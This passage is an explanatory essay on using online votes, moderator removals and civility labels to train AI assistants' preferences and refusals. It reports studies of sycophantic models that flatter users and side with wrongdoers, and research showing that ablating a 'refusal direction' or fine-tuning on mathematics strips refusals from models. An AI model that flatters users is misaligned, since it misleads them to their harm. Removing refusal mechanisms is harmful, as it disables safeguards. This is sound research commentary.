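Comments on news sites are a closer match, because readers press a button to recommend a comment. The Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments* found that visitors to the *New York Times* site recommended comments that included partisanship and incivility, while moderators rejected comments with profanity. So even on a moderated site, readers can deliberately approve of some of what an assistant ought to avoid. But incivility covers everything from slurs to calling a senator a coward, and readers may have recommended some comments for their sharp arguments, despite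 their tone.

### What makes a joke popular

Humour is a useful test because jokes often work by breaking a norm. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a joke's upvotes from its text, using about 550,000 jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes. Its predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the logarithm of the real upvote counts.

The researchers then had six language models write several punchlines for each of 10,000 joke setups. The setups were innocuous but came from jokes whose original punchlines used stereotypes. For each setup, the researchers kept the punchline with the highest predicted popularity and checked it for stereotypes and toxicity. Averaged across the models, predicted popularity was up to 7% higher for jokes with stereotypes and about 6% higher for toxic ones. For some individual models the increases reached 10% and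 20%.

The study measured how a trained scorer reacted to jokes written by machines, so it doesn't show that Reddit's users upvote offensive jokes. The scorer may have learned the pattern from their votes or inherited it from the underlying language model, and the researchers only speculate that the voters are the source. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because a scorer of this kind is what would train an assistant, but it matters a good deal for understanding what people reward.

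Dogra and colleagues also looked at satirical headlines that people had rated. Among headlines written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, stereotypes appeared in 20.5% of the ones rated funny (about 8 of 39) and 9.1% of the ones rated unfunny (about 5 of 55). With so few headlines, a few different ratings could have erased the gap. The toxicity results are even harder to interpret, because the automatic rater classed more than 80% of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

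Spangher and colleagues tested more directly which written criteria predict actual upvotes on r/Jokes. The strongest predictors were how shareable a joke was and how well it misdirected the reader before the reveal. Neither is about stereotypes as such, although a stereotype can be an easy way to set up a misdirection. Voters elsewhere on Reddit seem to share some of this taste, since *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that they favour jokes and informality.

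### Preferences that voters can't explain

Spangher and colleagues measured how fully the qualities that votes reward can be written down. With a complete list, a developer could keep the good ones and delete the rest. They assembled 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Some were community votes. Others came from gatekeepers, who accept or reject each submission, or from experts who pick the best of a pool, as a prize jury does.

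The researchers built three predictors for each task. The first used only computer programs, which could check things like length or whether code ran. The second also used written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and judgements, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had described. The researchers also searched widely for more criteria, estimated how much undiscovered ones could add, and tried to remove irrelevant clues such as the time of posting.

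Upvotes on stories in the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts show how the measure works. The written criteria scored 0.665 and the fully trained model 0.792, where guessing scores 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%.

When the two predictors chose different stories for the same prompt, the voters' favourite was the trained model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the other predictor's.

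Community votes were the hardest kind of judgement to explain with criteria, and expert selections were the easiest. For academic papers, criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations, which the researchers count as a kind of vote. The unexplained share also tended to grow with the number of people judging, but there were clear exceptions. On r/Jokes, where a crowd votes, the criteria captured about 85%.

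Votes hold information about good writing that a list of instructions would miss, which is a good reason to train a preference model on them. But this also means that a developer can't list everything the model will learn from them. The unexplained part could be rhythm and subtlety, or it could be a shared prejudice. Two people who looked at stories and articles where the gap was large mostly noticed clear writing, surprise and novelty, which is somewhat reassuring.

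Spangher and colleagues studied seven fields of creative or professional work, and none of their tasks involved judging whether someone should have refused a request. They suggest that unstated preferences could lead to safety failures, but they didn't test this. Norms about harm might be easier to state than literary taste, since people have long written laws and codes of conduct, or they might be just as hard to state in the borderline cases where an assistant most needs help.

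### Verdicts on the person asking

The strongest case for bystander votes on a question of values comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users comment with a verdict, readers vote on the comments, and after about 18 hours the forum labels the post with the top comment's verdict. Many posters are told they were in the wrong.

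Language models are much gentler with posters than the forum is. *ELEPHANT*, a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, measured sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It tested 11 models on posts from this forum that described clear wrongdoing, and on ordinary requests for advice. The models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. A later paper by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that models sided with posters in 51% of cases where the forum had ruled against them. In its experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship, but rated the flattering replies more highly.

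Bystanders would plausibly do better because a recipient who rates a reply is partly rating how it made her feel about herself. A stranger who reads that someone refused to attend her sister's wedding over the seating plan has nothing to lose by upvoting "you were wrong". If that is right, bystanders' votes could reward unwelcome criticism, which users' thumbs-up ratings tend not to do.

The comparison overstates the difference because the researchers selected posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, so the forum's rate of siding with the poster is zero by construction. Most posts on r/AmITheAsshole end with a verdict in the poster's favour. A fair test of flattery would also include cases where the poster was right, to measure whether bystanders wrongly condemn people as often as models wrongly excuse them. On the selected posts alone, a forum that judges people too harshly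 could look honest.

The forum's norms also matter. People go there to ask for blunt judgement, and readers know it. On a forum for people who are grieving, the same readers might upvote comfort, often rightly. Bystanders can also enjoy flattery when it is aimed at them. A comment that tells partisan readers they have been right all along can get votes from nearly all of them, and the *New York Times* recommendations fit that pattern. Bystander votes probably reduce the incentive to flatter the person asking, but not the incentive to flatter the crowd.

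The verdicts work best as a standard for judging assistants when the case is clear. If nearly everyone agrees that a man shouldn't have read his wife's diary aloud at dinner, a model that praises his openness has failed, almost regardless of which forum the verdict came from. In closer cases, the verdicts are much less reliable. Voters hear only one side of the story, and the label comes from a single top comment, which may have risen because of a few early votes. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from wealthy, English-speaking Western countries, so their view of what an adult child owes her parents may differ sharply from the view in Lagos or Seoul.

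*ELEPHANT* includes another test that avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a forum's verdict. Cheng and colleagues presented models with the same moral conflict from each person's side. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. Unless nobody was at fault, the model in those cases told at least one of the two users what they wanted to hear instead of the truth.

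## Moderation removals and civility labels as records of harm

Removals by moderators look like a better record of harm than votes, because a moderator who removes a comment has decided that it shouldn't be on the site, while people can upvote a comment for any reason. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, largely by its own rules.

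### How a comment gets removed

*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways a Reddit comment can be removed. Every subreddit must follow Reddit's site-wide policies, and its moderators can add local rules, though about half of all subreddits have none in writing. Users report comments they think break a rule. Many subreddits also run AutoModerator, a program that searches for listed words, users or websites. Some let it remove whatever it finds, while others have a moderator review each case. After a removal, the word "removed" replaces the comment's text, and the public record usually doesn't show whether a person or a program acted, or why.

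To recover the text, the researchers saved comments as people posted them and checked each one again 24 hours later. Over ten months they collected 4.6 million removed comments, nearly a quarter of which were replies to other removed comments. When moderators remove an insult, they often remove the replies too, so a polite request to calm down can get the same label as the insult. The researchers discarded such replies and kept 2.8 million removals from the 100 subreddits with the most removals. A developer who kept such replies would train on many labels that have nothing to do with the comment's own text.

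A comment that stays up hasn't necessarily passed any review, because moderators of large subreddits can't read everything. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how much moderators miss. The researchers trained a classifier on the removals of each of 97 popular subreddits and selected comments still up that at least 80 of the classifiers would have removed. Crowdworkers checked a sample of these against eight norms that nearly all the subreddits enforce, such as those against bigotry and personal attacks. By this measure, 6.25% of the comments still up in 2016–17 broke at least one norm, and 4.28% did in December 2020. Moderators had removed only about 5% of all violating comments in the first period and 11% in the second.

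Some subreddits allow vulgar, sexual or other comments that these norms forbid, so moderators left some violations up on purpose. But even if half the violations still up in 2016–17 were allowed, moderators would have removed only about 9% of the violations that weren't allowed.

They also removed some kinds of comment far more often than others:

| Kind of comment, 2016–17 | Share that moderators removed |
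|---|---|
| Pornographic links | 34.5% |
| Abuse or criticism of moderators | 26.2% |
| Claims that someone is too sensitive | 12.9% |
| Inflammatory political claims | 4.3% |
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs | 4.1% |

Moderators removed attacks on themselves about six times as often as slurs. This may be partly because they are more likely to see comments about themselves. The figures for rare categories are rough, since annotators checked only 776 removed comments from this period. Still, a model trained to recognize harm from these removals could easily learn that insulting a moderator is worse than insulting a woman.

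### Norms that communities share and norms they don't

Chandrasekharan and colleagues wanted to know which norms moderators enforced and how widely. They trained a separate classifier for each of their 100 subreddits and used it to predict which of the 2.8 million comments that subreddit would have removed. They then grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, sorted the comments into topics by their wording, and had three people read ten comments from each topic and name the norm those comments broke.

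Chandrasekharan and colleagues found eight norms among comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) also reports eight, with a looser threshold of 85. Several plainly concern harm, including the norms against racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. Others are harder to describe that way, such as the norms against criticizing moderators, attacking Reddit, and expressing views about Donald Trump that go against the subreddit's own. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that moderators remove the political comments because they derail discussion, not necessarily because everyone finds them abhorrent.

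Another 21 norms applied only in certain groups of subreddits, and 15 were each specific to one subreddit. Some subreddits remove comments that only express thanks or acknowledge a good point. On r/askscience, moderators remove explanations based on high-school science. These are sensible ways to keep a busy thread readable, but learning to avoid thanking people would not teach an assistant anything about harm.

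If a developer kept only the removals that most subreddits would agree on, they would discard some of the removals most relevant to an assistant, because some norms against harmful content are local. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appears as a norm violation in just one group of three subreddits, and pro-anorexic diet advice only on r/askscience.

A few local norms seem to conflict with honesty. In a group of 43 subreddits, the researchers found norms against excessive hedging and against using Wikipedia or other links to support an argument. If a preference model learned these norms, it might penalise an answer for admitting uncertainty or citing a source. The evidence for them is fairly weak. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score of 71%, and the norms describe what the classifiers would have removed rather than what moderators did remove. The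 published example of hedging seems to come from a quarrel, and moderators may simply have wanted to end it. For 32 of the 100 topics, the three readers couldn't identify any norm.

### How much of a removal label concerns harm

A count of norms doesn't show how often moderators enforce each one. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* by collecting removed comments where a moderator had replied with the number or exact wording of the rule broken. Their dataset, NormVio, contains about 20,000 removed comments and 32,000 comments that were left up on the same posts, from about 3,200 subreddits. Automatic classifiers sorted the rules by type.

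Only 55% of the removals enforced rules against incivility or hate speech. Most of the other categories cover problems such as spam, formatting, low-quality content and off-topic posts. Harassment and trolling have their own categories, so the share for all abuse may be higher. But moderators may explain removals more often to rude users than to spammers, which would make abuse look more common in NormVio than it is among removals generally.

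Figures from Park, Seering and Bernstein give a second estimate. In 2016–17, moderators left up about 16 million comments that broke one of the eight shared norms. If they removed 4.86% of all violating comments, that amounts to roughly 0.8 million comments. They removed about 2.8 million comments in total, so about 29% of the removed comments broke a shared norm. This is lower than 55% partly because the shared norms leave out a lot of ordinary rudeness that a "be civil" rule covers. Together, the two estimates suggest that roughly 30% to 60% of removals concern abuse or offence, and that the rest concern topic, format or local custom.

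The lower estimate also shows what would happen if a developer paired removed comments with standing ones at random and marked the standing ones as better. A removed comment would break a shared norm 29% of the time and a standing one 6.25% of the time, which gives these proportions:

| Which comment breaks a shared norm | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 67% |
| Only the removed comment | 27% |
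| Only the standing comment | 4% |
| Both | 2% |

When exactly one comment in a pair breaks a norm, that comment is labelled as worse about 86% of the time. So removals seldom teach a model the opposite of what its developer wants, at least about widely recognised offences. The bigger problem is that two thirds of pairs teach the model something else, such as a particular forum's formatting preferences.

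Votes on the same comments also reflect norm violations, but only weakly. In 2016–17, comments that broke a shared norm but were left up averaged 7.3 points, against 10.3 for all comments left up. In 2020 the averages were 6.1 and 12.2. Even the norm-breaking comments received more upvotes than downvotes on average.

Knowing the subreddit helps make sense of a removal. The NormVio researchers' models detected most kinds of violation better when given the community's name as well as the comment. When one user on a gaming subreddit called another a stupid idiot, the moderator cited the rule on civility. Moderators of a subreddit with a separate rule on harassment might have cited that rule instead. A preference model given only the comment has the problem of hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues described, because a thank-you that is welcome on one forum breaks a norm on another.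 Removals may be more useful for judging quality within a single forum. Spangher and colleagues use them this way, treating post removals on r/WritingPrompts as moderators' judgments of quality.

### Asking raters about attacks and toxicity

Researchers who want labels for offence alone usually ask people to provide them. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowdworkers judge each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue about articles and with each other. The crowdworkers answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?", and the possible answers separated attacks on the recipient, attacks on someone else and attacks the writer was only quoting.

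Personal attacks are rare on Wikipedia. Most raters saw one in only 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen comments. To find more, the researchers added 78,126 comments that users wrote around the time administrators blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Most of the comments were therefore selected using administrators' blocks, but paid raters decided which ones counted as attacks.

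Raters agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, which means they disagreed a little over half as often as they would have by chance. More detailed instructions may help. For *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a trained annotator labelled Reddit comments using a written list of attacks, such as vulgar insults and accusations of stupidity. In a check on 100 comments, the annotator and the first author agreed on 96. Because most comments aren't attacks, two people labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 87. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.69.

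Some disagreement among raters is informative. A comment that seven out of ten raters consider an attack is probably milder than one that all ten do. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some classifiers on the majority's verdict and others on the share of raters who saw an attack. Training on the share worked better even for predicting the majority's verdict. It raised the score of their best type of classifier from 95.9 to 96.6, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

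They then used a classifier to find attacks among all the comments from 2015. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated that administrators or moderators had warned or blocked the writer within a week of only 18% of attacks. Editors often delete attacks without punishing anyone, so this figure doesn't measure how many attacks were removed. Attacks also tended to cluster. A comment next to an attack was an attack 15.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a comment next to a harmless one. On Reddit, similar clustering would make pairs from a single thread less reliable than the random pairs in the calculation above.

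Civil Comments is a much larger corpus, with nearly two million comments from news sites that used a commenting system of the same name. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Daniel Borkan and colleagues, 2019) describes it. Each comment's toxicity score is the share of raters who called it toxic. Their instructions defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". A rater who follows this definition is predicting how a reader would feel about taking part in a conversation.

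### Whose judgement the labels record

Raters can also share a bias. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that, in several widely used collections of labelled tweets, those with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

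That correlation alone doesn't prove that the raters were biased, because the tweets may have differed in content as well as dialect. So Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing the dialect changed how raters labeled the same tweets. Raters who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were less likely to call it offensive. At least some of the original labels probably came from people misreading a dialect they didn't speak.

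Toxicity labels also vary with raters' beliefs. In a survey for *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

Classifiers can add their own crude errors. Park, Seering and Bernstein mention that an early version of Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, rated the one-word comment "Arabs" as 63% likely to be toxic and "I love fuhrer" as only 3%. Such classifiers have improved since, but the example shows how a model can learn which words appear in insults without learning what makes a comment insulting.

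One reply is that no rater is neutral, so developers should openly choose whose judgement to predict. *Jury Learning* (Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this. Its model uses a comment's text and information about each rater to predict how that rater would label the comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are Black women. The system repeatedly draws matching juries from the pool of raters, predicts their votes and reports the typical verdict.

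Suppose 60% of people who don't speak a dialect find a comment in it offensive, but only 10% of its speakers do. If speakers make up a tenth of the raters, 55% of all raters will call the comment offensive (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%), and a majority vote will label it toxic. On a jury with equal numbers from each group, the expected share is 35%, so the comment would usually pass. When Gordon and colleagues asked online community moderators to choose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifier's classifications.

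Jury learning makes the choice of whose judgments count explicit, but someone still has to make that choice. The model may also predict badly for groups with few raters, in which case its simulated jurors could reflect stereotypes of those groups. The method also requires data on who gave each label, which Reddit's removal records usually don't show. Without that data, a developer could weight subreddits differently, but couldn't use jury learning to predict how a different set of moderators would have treated a comment.

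### Toxicity scores in language-model training

Developers can use civility labels to train language models as well as to moderate forums. They usually train a base model on ordinary text and correct its behaviour later. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the labels from the start. They used Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on Civil Comments, to score every sentence in about two million documents from a large public collection. They then compared several ways of using the scores to train small models with 124 million parameters.

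Conditional training worked best overall. Before each sentence, the researchers inserted a "good" marker if its toxicity was below a threshold and a "bad" marker if it was above. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, but associated them with the "bad" marker. To get inoffensive text, the researchers started each output with the "good" marker. An ordinary model's outputs had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training lowered this to 0.0011. Starting with ordinary training and using the scores only for the last half or tenth of the data worked less well.

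The improvement was smaller than it looks in one respect, because Detoxify both labelled the training data and graded the results. If Detoxify wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, a model that avoids the dialect gets a better grade. The models also remained vulnerable to prompts that another language model wrote to provoke offensive replies. Over ten rounds of tests, models given conditional training resisted these prompts much better than models given ordinary training, but their toxicity was still rising in the final round.

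Two earlier papers measured side effects of detoxification. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Albert Xu and colleagues found that several methods made models worse at predicting text in African American English and text that mentions minority groups, compared with other text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Johannes Welbl and colleagues, reports a similar loss. Welbl and colleagues also had people read the detoxified models' output, and these readers often disagreed with the classifier about text it still scored as highly toxic. Beyond a certain point, developers were probably removing text that only the classifier rated as toxic.

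Conditional training might avoid some of this loss, because the model still sees the text that a filter would discard. Korbak and colleagues found that it roughly matched ordinary training on tests of language understanding. Those tests measured general ability, so they might not detect that a model had become worse at one dialect.

More recent work gives another reason to keep toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. This made toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting the models' internal activity during text generation. With that adjustment, a moderate amount of 4chan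 text gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than clean text did. It is uncertain whether this holds for much larger models, whose training data includes plenty of offensive text anyway. If it does, offensive comments are useful training material as long as developers can identify them, and civility labels are a rough way to do so.

### Polite answers to dangerous requests

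Suppose a user replies to the question about the former partner's messages with clear, friendly instructions and an offer of more help. Wulczyn and colleagues' raters would look for a personal attack and correctly find none. Raters for Civil Comments would ask whether the reply might drive someone out of the discussion, and would presumably decide that it wouldn't, since the former partner isn't in the discussion. A more diverse jury would give the same answer, because raters are asked only about the reply's wording, and they have judged that correctly.

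A preference model trained only on civility could even score a refusal lower than the instructions. Some raters might well call "What you're planning is abuse, and you should be ashamed" an attack, because it accuses the reader. Developers could avoid this scoring mistake by writing politer refusals, but civility labels would still not train the model to prefer a polite refusal to polite instructions.

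Removals record slightly more kinds of harm than civility labels do. NormVio includes rules against doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and piracy, which moderators can enforce even against polite comments. But its broad categories put doxxing under harassment and piracy under spam, so a developer would have to use its finer categories to find these cases. Moderators' reasons may also differ from an assistant's. The moderators of r/askscience might remove a post about losing weight by not eating because it could encourage an eating disorder, or because the forum doesn't allow personal anecdotes.

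Developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model have therefore selected text by subject rather than tone. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted relearning the removed material through 10,000 steps of further training on it. A civility filter would have left most of that material in place, because scientific papers are usually civil. But a subject filter can't distinguish a legitimate question from a dangerous one either. The filtered models could also still use such information when a prompt supplied it.

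An assistant has to judge the request and the reply together. Moderators sometimes do this when they delete a question because of what people could do with the answers, but the deletion leaves no example of how someone should have replied.

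## Whether human-written text contains refusals like an assistant's

To reply well to the person who wants to read a former partner's messages, an assistant would first have to recognise that granting the request would harm someone, even if the asker says it's for peace of mind. It would then decline, give a reason and, if it could, offer an alternative, such as help with getting over the breakup. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, gave similar instructions to the language models that wrote refusals for their training data. The models had to acknowledge the request without judging the person, say clearly that they couldn't fulfil it, explain why, suggest an alternative where one made sense, and stay respectful.

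If people already write refusals like an assistant's to each other, a model could learn to refuse from natural text, and votes could reward it for refusing well. People frequently refuse each other's requests, but mostly for different reasons than an assistant would, and often without writing anything.

### Who refuses whom

Linguists have studied refusals for decades, partly because they are hard to get right in a foreign language. *Pragmatic transfer and proficiency in refusals of Korean EFL learners* uses a written test that Leslie Beebe and colleagues published in 1990. Participants read short scenes and write how they would refuse a request, invitation, offer or suggestion from someone of higher, equal or lower status. The researcher then splits each answer into components. For example, "I'm sorry, I have to collect my son, but could we do Thursday?" contains an expression of regret,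 a reason and an alternative.

An ordinary refusal can therefore contain every part of an assistant's refusal except the recognition of harm. People usually give reasons based on their own circumstances, such as a lack of time or money. Those would be poor reasons for refusing to help someone spy, and an assistant that claimed to be busy would be lying. People also refuse on principle, which is closer to what an assistant needs. But because these tests ask participants to write refusals, they show what people know how to say and don't measure how often people say it online.

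Professionals sometimes refuse for reasons closer to an assistant's. A lawyer may tell a stranger that she can't advise him without knowing the facts of his case, and that he should hire someone local. She gives a reason and an alternative, but she is protecting him from bad advice and herself from liability. Forums ban personal medical or legal questions for similar reasons. A model that learned from their notices might handle the question about blood-pressure tablets cautiously, perhaps too cautiously, and still explain how to read someone's messages.

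On Stack Exchange, experienced users can vote to close a question, which stops new answers and puts a standard notice on the page. This is a group refusing one asker, usually because the question is unclear, off topic or a duplicate. Users of a programming site might close a question about spying on a phone for the same stated reason as a question about which laptop to buy. The notice isn't an answer, so it never enters the preference pairs that developers build from answers.

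Replies that challenge hateful posts come closest to an assistant's refusals in the values they express, since the person replying objects to harm done to others. Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, collected conversations from Reddit and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and paired them with replies meant to discourage the hateful writers. According to *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), the data include 7,641 different replies for Reddit and 21,747 for Gab. These replies recognise a harm and can explain it, but they don't decline a request, because nobody has asked for help.

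They also aren't natural, because Qian and colleagues paid crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk to write them. Forum members sometimes challenge hateful posts unprompted, but a developer may have trouble finding those replies because moderators often remove them along with the posts.

### Refusals that nobody writes

In conversation, someone who receives a request has to respond somehow, because the other person is waiting. A forum question is addressed to nobody in particular, so a reader who doesn't want to help can close the page.

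Suppose 1,000 people read the question about the former partner's messages, and 900 of them would refuse to help. If 30% of the 100 willing readers post a method and 1% of the unwilling ones post an objection, the thread will contain 30 methods and 9 objections. Only 23% of the replies are then refusals, although 90% of the readers were unwilling to help. Objections would outnumber methods if just over 3.3% of the unwilling readers objected. The mix of replies therefore depends heavily on how easily a subject provokes people to reply. A question about cruelty to a dog might draw many objections, while one about a dull kind of tax fraud might draw replies only from people who know how to commit it.

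Voting reduces this problem a little, because upvoting an objection takes much less effort than writing one. But somebody still has to write the first objection, and it has to be where the developer will look. On Stack Exchange, a reader who objects to a question will often comment beneath it, since the site reserves answers for responses that answer the question. Askell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues built their pairs by comparing answers, so their pairs would leave out such a comment even if it had a hundred upvotes.

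Silence also distorts what a language model learns from plain text without votes. Forum threads contain what people wrote after a harmful question but no trace of the readers who left without replying, so a model trained to predict these threads will tend to overestimate how willing people are to help. Novels, film scripts and published letters should have less of this bias, because an author who has one character ask another for poison normally has to write the second character's answer.

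### Base models that refuse

Some base models, which have only learned to predict text, often refuse harmful requests, and this suggests that human text contains usable refusals. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful instructions as the user's part of a dialogue and let three base models continue as the assistant: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both the base and chat versions refused only 3% of harmless requests.

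The count includes any model reply that begins with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It probably misses refusals that are worded differently, and it includes replies that decline on the grounds of not knowing how to help.

Kissane and colleagues also averaged each model's internal activations separately over 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". When they added this direction to the base models' activations, the models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, but also began refusing harmless ones. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals. Directions taken from the chat models also worked in the base models, so for Qwen and Gemma, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

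None of this shows where the mechanism came from. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people soon posted its output online, including its refusals. A base model trained on later text could have learned to refuse by imitating a chatbot. Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma sounded like a chatbot's.

LLaMA 1 is the best evidence that ChatGPT text in the training data isn't the whole explanation. Its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while the chat model built on it gave long moral explanations. Adding the refusal direction often made LLaMA 1 respond that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal". Removing the direction didn't stop it from refusing, so chat training may have changed this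 model more deeply than the other two.

The discussion below the post adds a fourth model, Pythia, with 12 billion parameters. Its training text, a collection called the Pile, dates from before chatbot transcripts were widely available. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt first described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. Because a sentence in the prompt can move the rate from 13% to 100%, the rate is weak evidence of how common refusals are in the training text. Kissane and colleagues also warn against reading much into the exact figures.

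Readers also pointed out that developers had altered some of the training text. Google filtered unsafe material from Gemma 2's data. Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen models to write training text for Qwen 2, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. If a developer deletes pages where people give harmful help, refusals make up a larger share of what remains. That could well have raised the rates for the two newer models, but this explanation is harder to apply to LLaMA 1.

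Ordinary human writing is probably the most likely source of the older models' refusals. One of the researchers suggests in the discussion that people very often write something like "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how", which would account for LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals. A model could learn to decline from such replies without learning anything about harm, but then it should have refused harmless requests nearly as often as harmful ones, unless the harmless ones were much easier to answer. The word "assistant" may also matter, because a model trained on enough fiction could predict that an assistant would refuse a request for a bomb and that a villain's henchman would agree.

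### Testing where the refusals came from

A later paper, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024), trained base models only on responses, without showing them the corresponding requests. The models could still recognise and reject unsafe requests afterwards, so they had presumably learned from ordinary text much of how to tell which requests deserve a refusal.

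The wording of assistants' refusals seems to come from the dialogues developers use to turn base models into assistants. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched for the stock sentences in which chatbots deny being conscious, comparing such dialogues with the text used to train two families of base model. The denials were common in the dialogues but almost entirely missing from the base models' text, even though one family's text included some chatbot transcripts. When she removed the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, the tuned models lost most of their trained way of describing themselves. Her study covers statements about consciousness, not refusals, and her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Still, refusals such as "As an AI, I cannot" are much the same kind of stock phrase.

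A cleaner test would use models that can't have read any chatbot output. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter base model trained only on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text stops in 1913. Talkie's developers also provide a modern counterpart with the same design and amount of training computation in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, a collection of downloadable models.

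A researcher could ask talkie and its twin for the same harmful help and compare how often they refuse. If talkie refused about as often, chatbot output couldn't be the main cause of refusals. She would need to use talkie's base version, because the developers trained its chat version partly on a modern language model's judgements. She would also need to ask about crimes that existed in 1930, such as poisoning or forgery, and allow for norms that have changed since.

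The evidence so far suggests that a model trained on human-written text learns to decline some harmful requests, though usually bluntly and often by claiming not to know the answer. Courteous explanations and offers of an alternative seem to come mainly from chatbot output or from text that developers commissioned.

### Refusals written for training

*ProsocialDialog (2022)* describes the kind of response that developers wanted but couldn't simply collect. When a user writes something unethical, rude or dangerous, the assistant should work out which social rule applies and guide the user towards it with constructive feedback. The project expresses these rules as short "rules of thumb", which developers can replace where norms differ between cultures or change over time. This approach emphasizes giving a reason and an alternative. If a user says he plans to read his wife's diary, the assistant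 might explain why people need privacy and ask what is worrying him.

Developers later broadened the list of requests that an assistant shouldn't simply carry out. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* describes a taxonomy by Faeze Brahman and colleagues (2024) that covers unsafe requests as well as incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions without a settled answer, and requests that treat the model as human. The right response may be a refusal, an admission that the model can't do the task, or an answer with a warning about possible errors. The researchers took some requests from existing datasets and generated others with GPT models.

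Human text probably contains more useful examples of some of these categories than of others. Forum members often ask for missing details, and good experts admit when a question has no settled answer. But a person has no reason to write "I'm a language model, so I don't have a favourite restaurant".

Both projects aim at an assistant's dialogue, whereas Maini and colleagues added refusals to a base model's pretraining text. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had language models turn the pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses. The harmful material in this dataset, RefuseWeb, came from real web pages, but the refusals were synthetic. They also had models rewrite less harmful pages with added context, and turn the refusal dialogues into "moral education" articles about why the behaviour was wrong.

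They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text, then gave all of them the same assistant training, including some safety examples. At that point nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The differences appeared after a further round of training on school mathematics problems, which has nothing to do with safety but tends to erode refusals:

| Text used to train the base model | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
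|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
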